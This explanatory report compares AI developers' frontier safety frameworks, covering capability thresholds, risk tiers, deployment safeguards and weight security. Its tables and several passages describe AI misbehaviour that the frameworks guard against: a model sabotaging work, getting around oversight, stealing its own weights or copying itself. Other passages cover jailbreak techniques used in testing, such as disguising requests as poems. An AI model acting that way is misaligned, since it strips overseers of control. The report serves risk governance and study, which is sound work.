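# Frontier safety frameworks compared: risk tiers, capability thresholds and the mitigation required before deployment

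## What a frontier safety framework does

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which abilities of its most capable models could lead to the most severe harms, how it will test for those abilities, and what protections it will put in place once a model has them. These harms are rare and very large: an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to make, a wave of automated cyberattacks, or AI systems that escape human control. Developers cover more ordinary problems, such as fraud or offensive output, in separate usage policies.

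Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed three months later, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. OpenAI (2025) pointed to its framework in its progress report for Paris. At least twelve companies have now published one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists features that recur in the frameworks, including conditions for halting development, tests that draw out a model's full abilities, and some form of internal and external oversight.

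Developers broadly agree that dangerous capabilities require safeguards, but they have disagreed about what those safeguards must achieve, and have changed their own requirements over time. A framework can require the risk to fall to a lower grade, say from high to medium, before a model is released. It can also allow release once the developer judges its safeguards sufficient, which gives outsiders less to check the release against.

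| Developer and document | First version | Later versions | Newest text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | 1.0 (19 September 2023) | 2.0 (15 October 2024), 2.1 (31 March 2025), 2.2 (14 May 2025), 3.0 (24 February 2026), 3.1 (2 April 2026), 3.2 (29 April 2026), 3.3 (26 May 2026) | 3.4 (8 July 2026) |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Beta (18 December 2023) | – | 2 (15 April 2025) |
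| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | 1.0 (17 May 2024) | 2.0 (4 February 2025), 3.0 (22 September 2025) | 3.1 (17 April 2026) |

Anthropic (2026) still lists version 3.4 as current on a page it last updated on 2 December 2026. OpenAI's framework is the oldest of the three in force, and the company has said it will change it. In August 2026, early tests suggested that Astra, then an upcoming model, might have reached the more serious of OpenAI's two thresholds for cyberattack. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the work as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates to 2023. OpenAI had published no new version by early December.

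### If a model can do this, then the developer does that

Every framework centers on conditional rules that require the developer to apply stated protections if a model reaches a stated level of ability. This level, called a capability threshold, is the point at which a model without safeguards could significantly raise the risk of severe harm.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets a threshold called High for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches it by giving meaningful help to "novices", people with only a basic technical background in the field, in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against what the same people could do with the tools of 2021, so a model that only repeats what a search engine would have found that year does not qualify. Once a model qualifies, OpenAI must protect it against theft to a set standard, and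 must have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it outside the company. The rule had its first serious use in June 2025, when OpenAI's models were approaching the threshold. The company then set out how it was strengthening safeguards, widening its tests and adding security controls, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

This structure is attractive because it adds protection when a model needs it. Below the threshold, the developer has no extra burden because the model is too weak to cause severe harm. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that, until then, its most advanced models had not been capable enough to pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards. The structure also lets a company decide how to respond before it has a finished and valuable model.

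An if-then rule of this kind can fail if the developer doesn't notice that a model has crossed the threshold, or hasn't written down in advance what happens next. OpenAI has not specified the safeguards for its upper threshold, Critical, which in biology covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Its rule is to halt further development until it has specified adequate ones. The same rule applies to cybersecurity, where OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It paused the work on Astra that fell short of newly tightened security requirements and let the work that met them continue. OpenAI therefore wrote much of its response after Astra had, quite possibly, already crossed the threshold.

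In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety and security measures would keep the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0 dropped the promise in that form. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a table that lists, for each capability threshold, what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. For a model that could significantly help people with undergraduate-level training to make and use chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve the set of safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its recommendation to the industry is more demanding. A developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe, whether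 by using the model or by stealing it.

Anthropic expects to meet that recommendation for this threshold but declines to guarantee it, and it will not commit to the full industry-wide list alone. It argues that risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". It has adopted some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same, and it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. The rewritten framework keeps the thresholds but removes the unconditional duty to stop when protections fall short.

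### From threat model to release decision

The three companies take much the same steps between suspecting that a model is dangerous and deciding whether to release it, though they use different terms. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the sequence most explicitly.

A framework begins with a threat model, a description of how a model could lead to severe harm, including the actor, the steps and the outcome. In biology, the actor might be a small group with some laboratory training, the steps would be obtaining, growing and releasing a known pathogen, and the outcome would be mass casualties. The threat model determines the capability threshold. Google analyses the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then sets its threshold, which it calls a Critical Capability Level, at the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause that harm.

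Next, the developer estimates the model's inherent risk, which some frameworks call pre-mitigation risk. This is the risk the model would pose with no safeguards. In practice, this mostly means testing what the model can do. Google runs "early warning evaluations" built around the threat model, and gives the model extra software and computing power so that the result reflects what a determined user could get out of it. It also sets an alert threshold slightly below the actual threshold, in case a model crosses the actual one between rounds of testing. If the model is below every threshold, Google deems the risk acceptable for further development and deployment.

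A model that has reached a threshold needs two sorts of protection. Deployment safeguards are measures against harmful use, or harmful action, by a model that is running. In plans it first published in October 2024, Anthropic (2026) described four layers of them:

- access controls, under which vetted partners with a beneficial purpose can have looser restrictions than the general public;
- classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers in real time and can cut an answer off;
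- slower and more thorough monitoring after the fact;
- a rapid response to new jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get around a model's restrictions.

Security controls protect the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from theft and tampering. Anthropic's plans included requiring more than one person to authorise access to the weights and planting fake weights as bait for intruders. Deployment safeguards offer little protection without such controls, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards and run the model.

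The risk that remains after mitigations is called residual risk, or post-mitigation risk. To estimate it, Google tests its safeguards with red teams, people who play the attacker, and also considers how many users will have access, how often people have tried this sort of misuse before, and what other companies' models already offer. Several of these factors don't depend on how well the safeguards work. For example, a small private release carries less residual risk than a public one with the same classifiers, and the estimate can fall because a competitor has released an equally capable model with weaker protection.

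For the gravest risks, the developer writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is acceptably safe in a stated use. The practice comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Google requires a safety case when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, and a simpler assessment of residual risk when it reaches only a Tracked Capability Level, its threshold for lesser harm. OpenAI has begun to extend the idea from release to training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that AI developers could yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or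 reactors.

Someone must then decide whether the safeguards are adequate. At Google, the "appropriate governance function" must find the residual risk acceptable before an external release. At OpenAI, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on them, which leadership approves or rejects. Neither company attaches a probability to "acceptable" or "sufficiently". Google says its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, and that mitigation should be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". Its decision is also provisional, since incidents after release can lead it to revise the safety case.

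### Which harms count

All of this applies only to harms above a certain size, and the three developers draw that line in different places.

OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed two hundred people would not qualify, nor would a cyberattack that cost ten billion dollars. OpenAI says it set the bar high on purpose, so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms.

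OpenAI applies its thresholds to a severe risk only if the risk meets four other conditions. The company must be able to trace a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm, and to measure the capability. The harm must be "net new", meaning that an attacker could not already cause it at the same scale and cost with the tools of about 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy once it has begun, which excludes damage that builds up slowly and that society could still correct.

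OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion, the risk that a model could talk people into almost anything. Version 2 dropped the category because, OpenAI said, it did not fit the criteria. In his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called that argument "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society at large, but said OpenAI still had to do its part. Google, by contrast, keeps a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation, though it calls the level exploratory and the research behind it nascent. Google's level also requires harm "at severe scale", so the difference seems to come mostly from OpenAI's other criteria.

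Anthropic reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for the worst harms advanced AI might cause, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Taken literally, this is a far higher bar than OpenAI's. An attack that killed five thousand people would be severe harm under OpenAI's definition, but it would not threaten humanity's survival or, in most cases, the stability of global systems. Anthropic's definition gives examples but no figures, so it leaves room for argument. Anthropic is more specific about newly invented chemical and biological weapons, where it refers to events with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse, which implies millions of deaths. The difference in wording probably matters less for known biological weapons, because both companies set a threshold at meaningful help to people with basic training. It matters more for purely economic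 damage, which OpenAI measures in dollars and Anthropic's definition does not mention.

Google grades harm as "severe" or "significant" but defines neither word, even in its glossary, so a reader cannot tell whether an attack that killed five hundred people would count as severe. But Google is the only one of the three with a formal lower threshold for harm that is significant but not severe. These Tracked Capability Levels, new in version 3.1, cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models with enough stealth and situational awareness to undermine human control. Google has set none for cyberattack or manipulation, so lesser harms there fall outside its thresholds.

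These are the companies' own definitions. The law may use others, so a single model can fall under two definitions of catastrophic risk from the same developer. Anthropic deals with statutory terms, such as those in California's frontier AI law, in separate compliance documents. OpenAI did the same in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which says that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

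## Risk tiers and the rule that risk must be brought down a tier

The word "high" has two meanings in frontier safety frameworks. It can name a risk tier, which grades how much danger a model poses in a particular setting. Safeguards can lower that grade. A model that would give a novice real help with a pathogen poses a high risk if it answers everyone, and a smaller one if reliable filters block those answers. "High" can also name a capability threshold, which concerns what the model is able to do. Filters, monitoring and access limits don't change that ability.

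A developer that grades risk can promise to bring a model down from high to medium before releasing it. Safeguards don't lower a model's capability grade, so a developer that grades capability needs some other test of whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI switched from grading risk to grading capability. Meta still requires the risk to come down before release.

### OpenAI's scorecard of 2023

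OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four categories of risk, each with four levels. OpenAI called the levels speculative and expected to revise them.

| Level | Cyberattack | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Persuasion | Model autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Helps only with side tasks such as translation | Offers about as much as textbooks and search engines | Matches a low-quality article | Takes single actions on explicit instruction |
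| Medium | Makes skilled operators much faster at key tasks | Helps existing experts make a known threat | Matches typical human writing, such as a newspaper op-ed | Chains actions together and acquires resources, such as a rented server |
| High | Develops valuable exploits against hardened targets unaided, or carries out a whole attack from a detailed plan | Helps an expert develop a new threat, or anyone with basic training make a threat | Matches a "country-wide change agent" | Does open-ended machine-learning work that is a significant step towards self-improvement |
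| Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in all software unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, helps anyone at all make a known one, or automates the whole process | Convinces almost anyone to act against their own interest | Survives and copies itself in the wild, steals its own weights, or does AI research fully autonomously |

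OpenAI called these risk levels, but nearly every entry describes an ability. The two meanings of "high" were therefore tangled from the start.

OpenAI planned to score each model twice in each category. For the pre-mitigation score, staff would test versions of the model without safeguards, including some specially trained for the misuse being tested, to find the worst case they knew how to produce. They would repeat the tests throughout training, and whenever effective computing power had more than doubled. For the post-mitigation score, they would run the same tests on the model with its safeguards in place. In an invented scorecard that OpenAI published as an illustration, a model scores medium for autonomy before mitigation, partly because it can complete some freelance jobs with assistance. With safeguards, it completes none, and the score drops to low.

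OpenAI would release a model only if its post-mitigation score was medium or below, and would develop it further only if that score was high or below. Exceeding the limit in one category was enough to block release or further development, though work that made the model safer could continue. If a model scored critical before mitigation, OpenAI also wanted dependable evidence that the model would not begin critical-risk tasks unless explicitly told to.

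In one of OpenAI's examples, a newly trained model scores high for persuasion. The Safety Advisory Group accepts the finding and proposes safeguards, the company's leadership agrees, and the board does not overrule the decision. The testing team then keeps scoring the model with and without the safeguards. OpenAI releases the model once it scores medium with safeguards and outside auditors have confirmed the result, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found". In a second example, staff discover a better prompting technique and now expect a model still in training to reach critical for cyberattack within six months. OpenAI stops training that model until it has safeguards that will keep the score with safeguards at high.

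Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the framework had exceeded his expectations. But he thought its critical thresholds were too high, and he warned that it relied on "honoring its spirit and not gaming the metrics".

OpenAI probably never had to bring a model down from high by adding safeguards, so the hardest part of this rule went untested there. The company said in April 2025 that its models had so far been too weak to pose severe risks even without safeguards, which suggests that none had scored high before mitigation.

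### Meta's version, and its replacement

Meta (2025) adopted a similar rule with three tiers. It began with catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people of low or moderate skill, and wrote threat scenarios that described an essential part of the path to each outcome. A model's tier depended on how much it would help someone carry out a scenario.

A moderate model would give no significant "uplift" (extra help beyond what existing resources provide), and Meta could release it. A high model would give significant uplift, but not enough to make a scenario achievable. Meta would restrict such a model to a core research team and would not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. A critical model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario, and Meta could not mitigate that risk in the planned deployment, so it would stop development.

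Meta left itself an unusual way to lower a critical rating. It would pause work and investigate whether other barriers to the catastrophe remained. If it found some, it would add them to the framework as new threat scenarios and reassess the model, which could then move down to high. This is partly reasonable, because a terrorist with perfect laboratory instructions may still be unable to obtain the pathogen. But the model's tier would fall without any new safeguard, because Meta would have changed the threat scenarios after seeing the test results.

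Critics found the boundaries loose in other ways. Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* asked whether a model still "uniquely" enables an attack if another model or a small group of human experts could do the same. It also objected that a model which helped with only one important step might escape the thresholds. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the post *Meta Frontier AI Framework* called the whole commitment "very high-level". Meta conceded part of the point, writing that the science of evaluation could not yet provide definitive numbers for uplift, so senior staff would make the final judgement.

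On 8 April 2026 Meta published its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it described in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) as a "significantly updated and more rigorous version" of its earlier framework. Meta may still deploy a high or critical model only if it has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to that of a "moderate or lower" model, but the tiers are defined differently. A model is now high if deploying it "could substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, and critical if continuing to develop it could do so alone. The earlier "uniquely enable" test remains only as a second way for a model to qualify as critical. Meta also added scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system.

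| Rule | Condition for release | Condition for further development | What determines security |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Medium or below after mitigation | High or below after mitigation | Score before mitigation |
| Meta, 2025 | Moderate | Stop at critical until adequate mitigations exist | Tier, with no statement of whether safeguards count |
| Meta, 2026 | Moderate or lower after mitigation | At critical, risk "within acceptable levels" | Tier before mitigation |

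The short instructions beside each tier are softer than before. "Do not release" has become "Deploy with mitigations", and "Stop development" has become "Develop with mitigations". This changes little for models in the high tier, since the 2025 rule also allowed release once the risk had been reduced. For models in the critical tier, the new text is inconsistent. Meta's summary table allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are within "acceptable levels", but the explanation that follows requires safeguards that bring the risk to moderate or lower, which is much easier to check.

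Unlike OpenAI, Meta has had to use its rule. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* of April 2026 rated Muse Spark, the model behind the Meta AI assistant, as high risk for chemical and biological weapons before mitigation. In tests of technical steps that would normally hold an attacker back, a version of the model with little refusal training earned at least half the available points on 10 of 15 chemical weapons tasks. Meta added refusals, long-term monitoring of users and measures to deter persistent misuse. It judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower and released the model.

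Its successor went through the same process in July. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) again rates chemical and biological risks as high before mitigation, and Meta could not rule out the same rating for cyberattack. It put the remaining risk at moderate or lower in both areas, and opened the model to outside developers as well as users of its own assistant. The report explains that Meta now defines "high risk" by a model's capabilities, so "high" describes what the model can do without safeguards, and "moderate or lower" describes the danger that remains with them.

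### What it takes to apply the rule

A developer that promises to bring risk down a tier needs a way to measure the risk after mitigation, a fixed boundary between tiers, and the willingness to withhold the model while its risk is above that boundary.

Measuring the risk that remains after mitigation has proved the most difficult. OpenAI's method in 2023 was to repeat the capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, an approach it called "flawed" in 2025. OpenAI gave little explanation, but one problem is that a model that refuses to discuss pathogens will do badly on a test of pathogen knowledge whether its refusals are robust or flimsy, unless the testers work hard to get past them. OpenAI did intend to look for the worst known case here too, but the score then depends on how hard the testers try. Other safeguards don't affect the score at all. For example, OpenAI suggested that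 limiting a model to trusted parties could be an effective mitigation, but the model would still answer every test question as well as before.

Meta relies on a judgement about threat scenarios, backed by tests of the safeguards. For biology, it gives an illustrative standard based on BioTIER, a set of 501 risky prompts. The model should refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time, and at least 40 percent of the time when testers use a typical range of jailbreaks. The deployed Muse Spark assistant refused 98 percent of the plain prompts, and between about 93 and 99 percent under each of five kinds of attack.

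The standard is weak, though. A model could give harmful answers to three in five of the disguised requests and still meet it, and an attacker who can keep asking needs only one useful answer. Meta has other layers of protection and says it may raise the figures for more capable models or riskier deployments. But it does not explain why a model that meets the 80 and 40 percent figures could not "substantially contribute" to an attack, which is what a rating of moderate or lower is supposed to mean.

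In biology, OpenAI rated a model medium risk if it helped experts and high risk if it helped people with basic training. The rule therefore allowed OpenAI to release a model that made experts more effective at producing a known weapon. OpenAI reasoned that the risk there was limited because such people already had considerable expertise and reputations. For models rated high or above, the rule made no exception for a model's benefits or for what competitors had released. Meta was less strict in 2025. It said it would weigh benefits as well as risks for any model below critical, including models rated high, which it had said it would not release.

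In every case, the company itself decided whether to withhold a model. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a person they chose made the decision, and only the board could reverse it. Outsiders benefited from being able to compare a published score with a published limit. But the developer also produced the score, so a company that badly wanted to release a model had a strong incentive to find that its safeguards had worked, a weakness Mowshowitz pointed out.

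### Jailbreaks, theft and open weights

A model gets a single post-mitigation tier, but the strength of its safeguards depends on who is attacking them. Meta tested Muse Spark's chemical and biological refusals with fixed templates, such as hiding a request in a poem or an encyclopedia article, and listed attacks that adapt to the model's answers as future work. In a separate test of other forbidden content, Meta used adaptive attackers, which succeeded 44.6 percent of the time, compared with 37.6 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 31.7 percent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The results show that a model can do well against fixed attacks and much worse against adaptive ones, but they don't show that the biological safeguards would have failed, because the test left out the filters around the finished product.

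Even the adaptive result is hard to interpret. In July Meta reported a success rate of 25.2 percent for the original Muse Spark on a test of the same name, and 0.5 percent for version 1.1. The drop to 0.5 percent suggests a large improvement, but the 25.2 percent figure suggests that a test's set-up can move a score by almost twenty points, which is worrying if a release depends on that score.

A safeguard may also work on the day of release and fail a month later. Under OpenAI's 2023 rule, a jailbreak that restored the model's high-level abilities would presumably have returned its post-mitigation score to high. OpenAI said it would "not continue with deployment" of such a model. Read strictly, this meant withdrawing the product until the problem was fixed. OpenAI planned to update the scorecard as it learned of misuse, but it never specified how serious a jailbreak had to be to change the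 score, or how quickly it would act. If OpenAI could leave the score unchanged while it worked on a fix, the model would stay on sale at a risk above the limit.

A thief who steals a model's weights could strip out its safeguards, so OpenAI tied security to the model's risk score before mitigation. Once that score reached high, or OpenAI expected it to, the company would tighten security, for example by restricting access to a short list of named people. Better refusals could lower the post-mitigation score used to decide on release, but they would not loosen the protection of the weights.

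Meta's 2025 framework required strict access controls for a high-risk model and made security for a moderate-risk one depend on the release strategy, but it did not say which rule applied to a high-risk model that safeguards had brought down to moderate. Meta's 2026 framework resolves this by basing security on the model's tier before mitigation. Neither Meta nor OpenAI assigned a tier to the risk of theft of model weights. OpenAI let its security team judge whether the controls were adequate, so a model could in principle pass the release test while its weights were poorly protected.

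Once a developer publishes a model's weights, protecting them from theft is pointless, and almost all the measures that might lower the risk tier of an online service no longer count. The main exception is removing the dangerous ability, for example by leaving certain material out of the training data, provided that users cannot easily train it back in. For a model that is high-risk before mitigation, the rule usually means keeping the weights private.

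This matters most for Meta, which has long published its models and said in 2025 that it intended to continue. In its current framework, Meta commits to considering attackers who can retrain an openly released model. It also plans to train such a model on the dangerous subject to estimate the most an attacker could do with it. Meta ran no tests of malicious retraining for Muse Spark because it assumed that users would not have the weights. The moderate rating therefore applies to Muse Spark as an online service, and Meta would need a new assessment before publishing the weights.

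### Why OpenAI removed "low" and "medium"

OpenAI dropped the two lower levels in version 2 of its framework, in April 2025. It explained in its list of changes that the levels "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work".

That explanation is easy to accept for "low", which had no rule attached to it, but "medium" was the limit for release. Just two months earlier, in February 2025, OpenAI's *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) had repeated that only models with a post-mitigation score of medium or below could be deployed. The explanation holds in a narrow sense, because if no model had reached high, staff had never had to bring one down. But a limit can matter before any model reaches it, because the company knows in advance what it will have to achieve.

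The change can also be read less charitably because of its timing. Shortly before OpenAI was likely to have a High model, it removed the tier to which such a model would have had to be brought down. It wrote in the same document that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm, and by June its models were approaching High in biology.

OpenAI had better arguments for the change than the one it gave. It no longer trusted capability tests repeated on a model with safeguards, and had no other established way to assign a post-mitigation score. It also wanted to separate capability from risk, and stressed that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability". Once High describes a model's capability, it makes little sense to require that safeguards bring the model down to Medium.

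The definition of "high" in biology barely changed in version 2. In 2023 a model was rated high if, among other things, it gave meaningful help to anyone with basic training, which is close to the "novices" test in version 2. But a model rated high no longer has to reach a lower grade. Instead, its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

OpenAI could have separated capability from risk and still kept a target for the risk that remains. Meta grades the unprotected model by its capabilities and still requires the residual risk to be moderate or lower. Meta's target depends heavily on judgement, but it commits the company to claiming that the protected model could not substantially contribute to a catastrophe, which outsiders can dispute. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group still assesses residual risk for each deployment the framework covers, but OpenAI no longer publishes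 a grade that the risk must be brought down to.

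## The capability thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI no longer requires a model to be brought down to a set risk grade, so most of its duties begin at the High threshold. Anthropic and Google also reserve their strongest protections for models that have crossed a threshold. The wording of a threshold can therefore determine how well a developer protects a dangerous model, or whether it treats the model as dangerous at all.

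OpenAI mostly defines its capability thresholds by what a model can do. Google defines its thresholds by the harm that would follow, and Anthropic mixes the two. The table summarises the thresholds in the three companies' current frameworks.

| Area | Threshold | Who gains the ability | What they could do | How severe the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Make or obtain a weapon and use it | Serious potential for catastrophic damage |
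| | Anthropic, new weapons | A well-funded team that lacks a world-leading specialist | Design a new agent and deploy it | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| | OpenAI, High | People with basic training in the field | Create a known threat | More frequent terrorist attacks |
| | OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or the model itself with laboratory equipment | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole production of a new or regulated one | Possibly millions of deaths |
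| | Google, Tracked | People with low to medium resources | Carry out an attack in one of Google's reference scenarios | Significant |
| | Google, Critical | People with low to medium resources | Carry out an attack in one of Google's reference scenarios | Severe |
| Cyberattack | Anthropic | No threshold | – | – |
| | OpenAI, High | Attackers in general | Scale up attacks by automating them | Many more attacks of existing kinds |
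| | OpenAI, Critical | The model, with little or no guidance | Exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or invent and carry out new kinds of attack | Possible catastrophe caused by a single actor |
| | Google, Critical | Attackers in general | Carry out high-impact attacks | Severe |
| Automated AI research | Anthropic | The developer | Replace its whole research staff, or double the pace of AI progress | Threats to international security or the balance of power |
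| | OpenAI, High | OpenAI's researchers | Work as if each had a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Self-improvement may be starting to accelerate |
| | OpenAI, Critical | The developer | Automate AI research fully | Oversight can no longer keep up with new risks |
| | Google, Critical (acceleration) | The developer | Speed up AI progress substantially | Lasting damage to society's ability to govern AI |
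| | Google, Critical (automation) | The developer | Automate the work of any Google team that improves AI | Possible catastrophe |
| Misalignment | Anthropic | The model | Commit sabotage where people rely on it heavily | Much higher odds of a later global catastrophe |
| | OpenAI | No threshold; under research | – | – |
| | Google, Tracked | The model | Get around basic oversight | Significant loss of human control |
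| Manipulation | Anthropic | No threshold | – | – |
| | OpenAI | No threshold since April 2025 | – | – |
| | Google, Critical (exploratory) | People who misuse the model | Change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | Severe |

### Known weapons and new ones

For known biological weapons, the main concern is people who could not make one without help. Anthropic and OpenAI define those people by their training, while Google defines them by their resources. An experienced virologist working alone with little money would meet Google's definition but would not be a novice under OpenAI's.

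OpenAI's threshold covers creating a known threat, while Anthropic's also covers using it. A model that taught someone to grow a pathogen but didn't help them spread it might reach OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. The difference may be smaller in testing, because OpenAI's biological tests cover an attack from the first idea to release.

The thresholds for new weapons differ more. Anthropic considers a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, but none of the few hundred specialists in the world who could do the hardest part. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace the specialist, from designing the agent to dispersing it. OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns help to an expert. A model that let a specialist build something they could not have built alone could therefore be Critical at OpenAI, but it would not meet Anthropic's threshold if the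 team still needed the specialist.

In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. It revised this threshold in May 2026 to match the intended threat more closely. The current wording concerns a scarce skill, which either a state or a private group could lack.

A model can also reach OpenAI's Critical threshold without creating a new weapon. It qualifies if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the full production cycle of a "regulated or novel" biological threat without human intervention, and "regulated" includes agents that scientists already know. At Anthropic, a model that automated the production of a known pathogen would fall under the threshold for known weapons.

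Google has no separate threshold for new weapons, but its two levels cover radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical and biological ones. Anthropic's table omits radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI moved them in 2025 to its Research Categories, which it studies without setting a threshold.

OpenAI's reasons for that move show how it applies its five criteria for tracking a category, which it based partly on Meta's framework. The risk from nuclear weapons is plainly severe, but a tracked risk must also be measurable. OpenAI says the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, so it cannot study the subject fully outside a classified setting. It also cites physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material. The criteria can therefore keep a grave danger off the tracked list because the company cannot measure it. That is reasonable for a testing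 programme, but it makes the list a poor guide to which dangers are most serious.

### How severe the harm must be

OpenAI uses its definition of severe harm to help decide which subjects to track. Within each subject, the threshold depends on the help the model gives. The High threshold for biology, for example, contains no casualty figure.

OpenAI's legal compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers harms with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, far lower than the thousands of deaths in the *Preparedness Framework*. Yet its second and third tiers for biology repeat the *Preparedness Framework*'s High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. The definitions of harm therefore seem to have little effect on how capable a model must be to cross a threshold.

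Google includes the size of the harm in its thresholds, which lets it add a lower level. Its Tracked and Critical levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concern the same actors and reference scenarios, but the resulting harm would be significant at the Tracked level and severe at the Critical level. A model that helped a small group attack a single building with a chemical agent might reach only the Tracked level.

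Google's Tracked levels carry lighter requirements than its Critical levels. Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing a model that reaches a Tracked level, but it recommends no security level for the model's weights. Its alert thresholds apply only to Critical levels. Google says it may add Tracked levels for other risks as its analysis develops.

Google's new Tracked levels describe a model before mitigation. When a model reaches one, Google must assess the risk more closely. This differs from OpenAI's old medium tier, which set the maximum risk allowed after mitigation.

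### The baseline for measuring help

A model increases danger only if it adds to what an attacker could already do, so the size of the increase depends on the starting point. As an invented example, suppose a group has a 2 percent chance of making a weapon with textbooks and search engines, 4 percent with the best chatbot of 2023, and 6 percent with a new model. The new model triples the group's chances compared with textbooks and search engines, but raises them by half compared with the chatbot.

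OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. For its misuse thresholds, Google measures added harm compared with a world without generative AI. The two baselines are similar because both largely exclude help from modern chatbots. However, Google's has no fixed date, so advances in other technology could raise it. For example, if laboratory equipment became much easier to use, attackers could do more without generative AI, which would raise Google's baseline but not OpenAI's.

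Anthropic's threshold for new weapons has the highest baseline of the three. It depends on whether a team would need a rare specialist "in a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023", so help that those models could already give doesn't count. For known weapons, Anthropic says only that the model must "significantly help", and gives no baseline. It is therefore unclear whether a model could cross that threshold by giving help that chatbots were already giving in 2023.

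Baselines fixed in 2021, in 2023 or before generative AI capture the total improvement across models, which a comparison with whatever is on the market can miss. If each model had to be much more helpful than the one before to cross a threshold, a series of small improvements could take an attacker from no chance of success to a good one without any model crossing it.

### Cyberattack, and Anthropic's missing row

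A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattack if it removes the bottlenecks that now stop attackers from working at scale, by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws. It reaches Critical if, when equipped with tools, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. A model that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal also qualifies as Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra is the first model the company has placed at Critical.

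OpenAI's wording doesn't specify the attacker. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* adds that a model at the equivalent of High gives substantial help to "small organizations", which suggests that OpenAI has criminal groups in mind more than states.

Google defines its cyber threshold by harm, not technical ability. A model reaches it by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". Suppose that a model can find and exploit software flaws automatically, but software makers use it to repair most of them first. OpenAI would rate the model High for the ability alone, while Google could argue that the added harm was too small to meet its threshold. Google already cites automated defence as a reason not to recommend stronger security for such models. Its approach follows the harm more closely, but requires a forecast of how attackers and defenders will behave,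 which outsiders would find hard to check.

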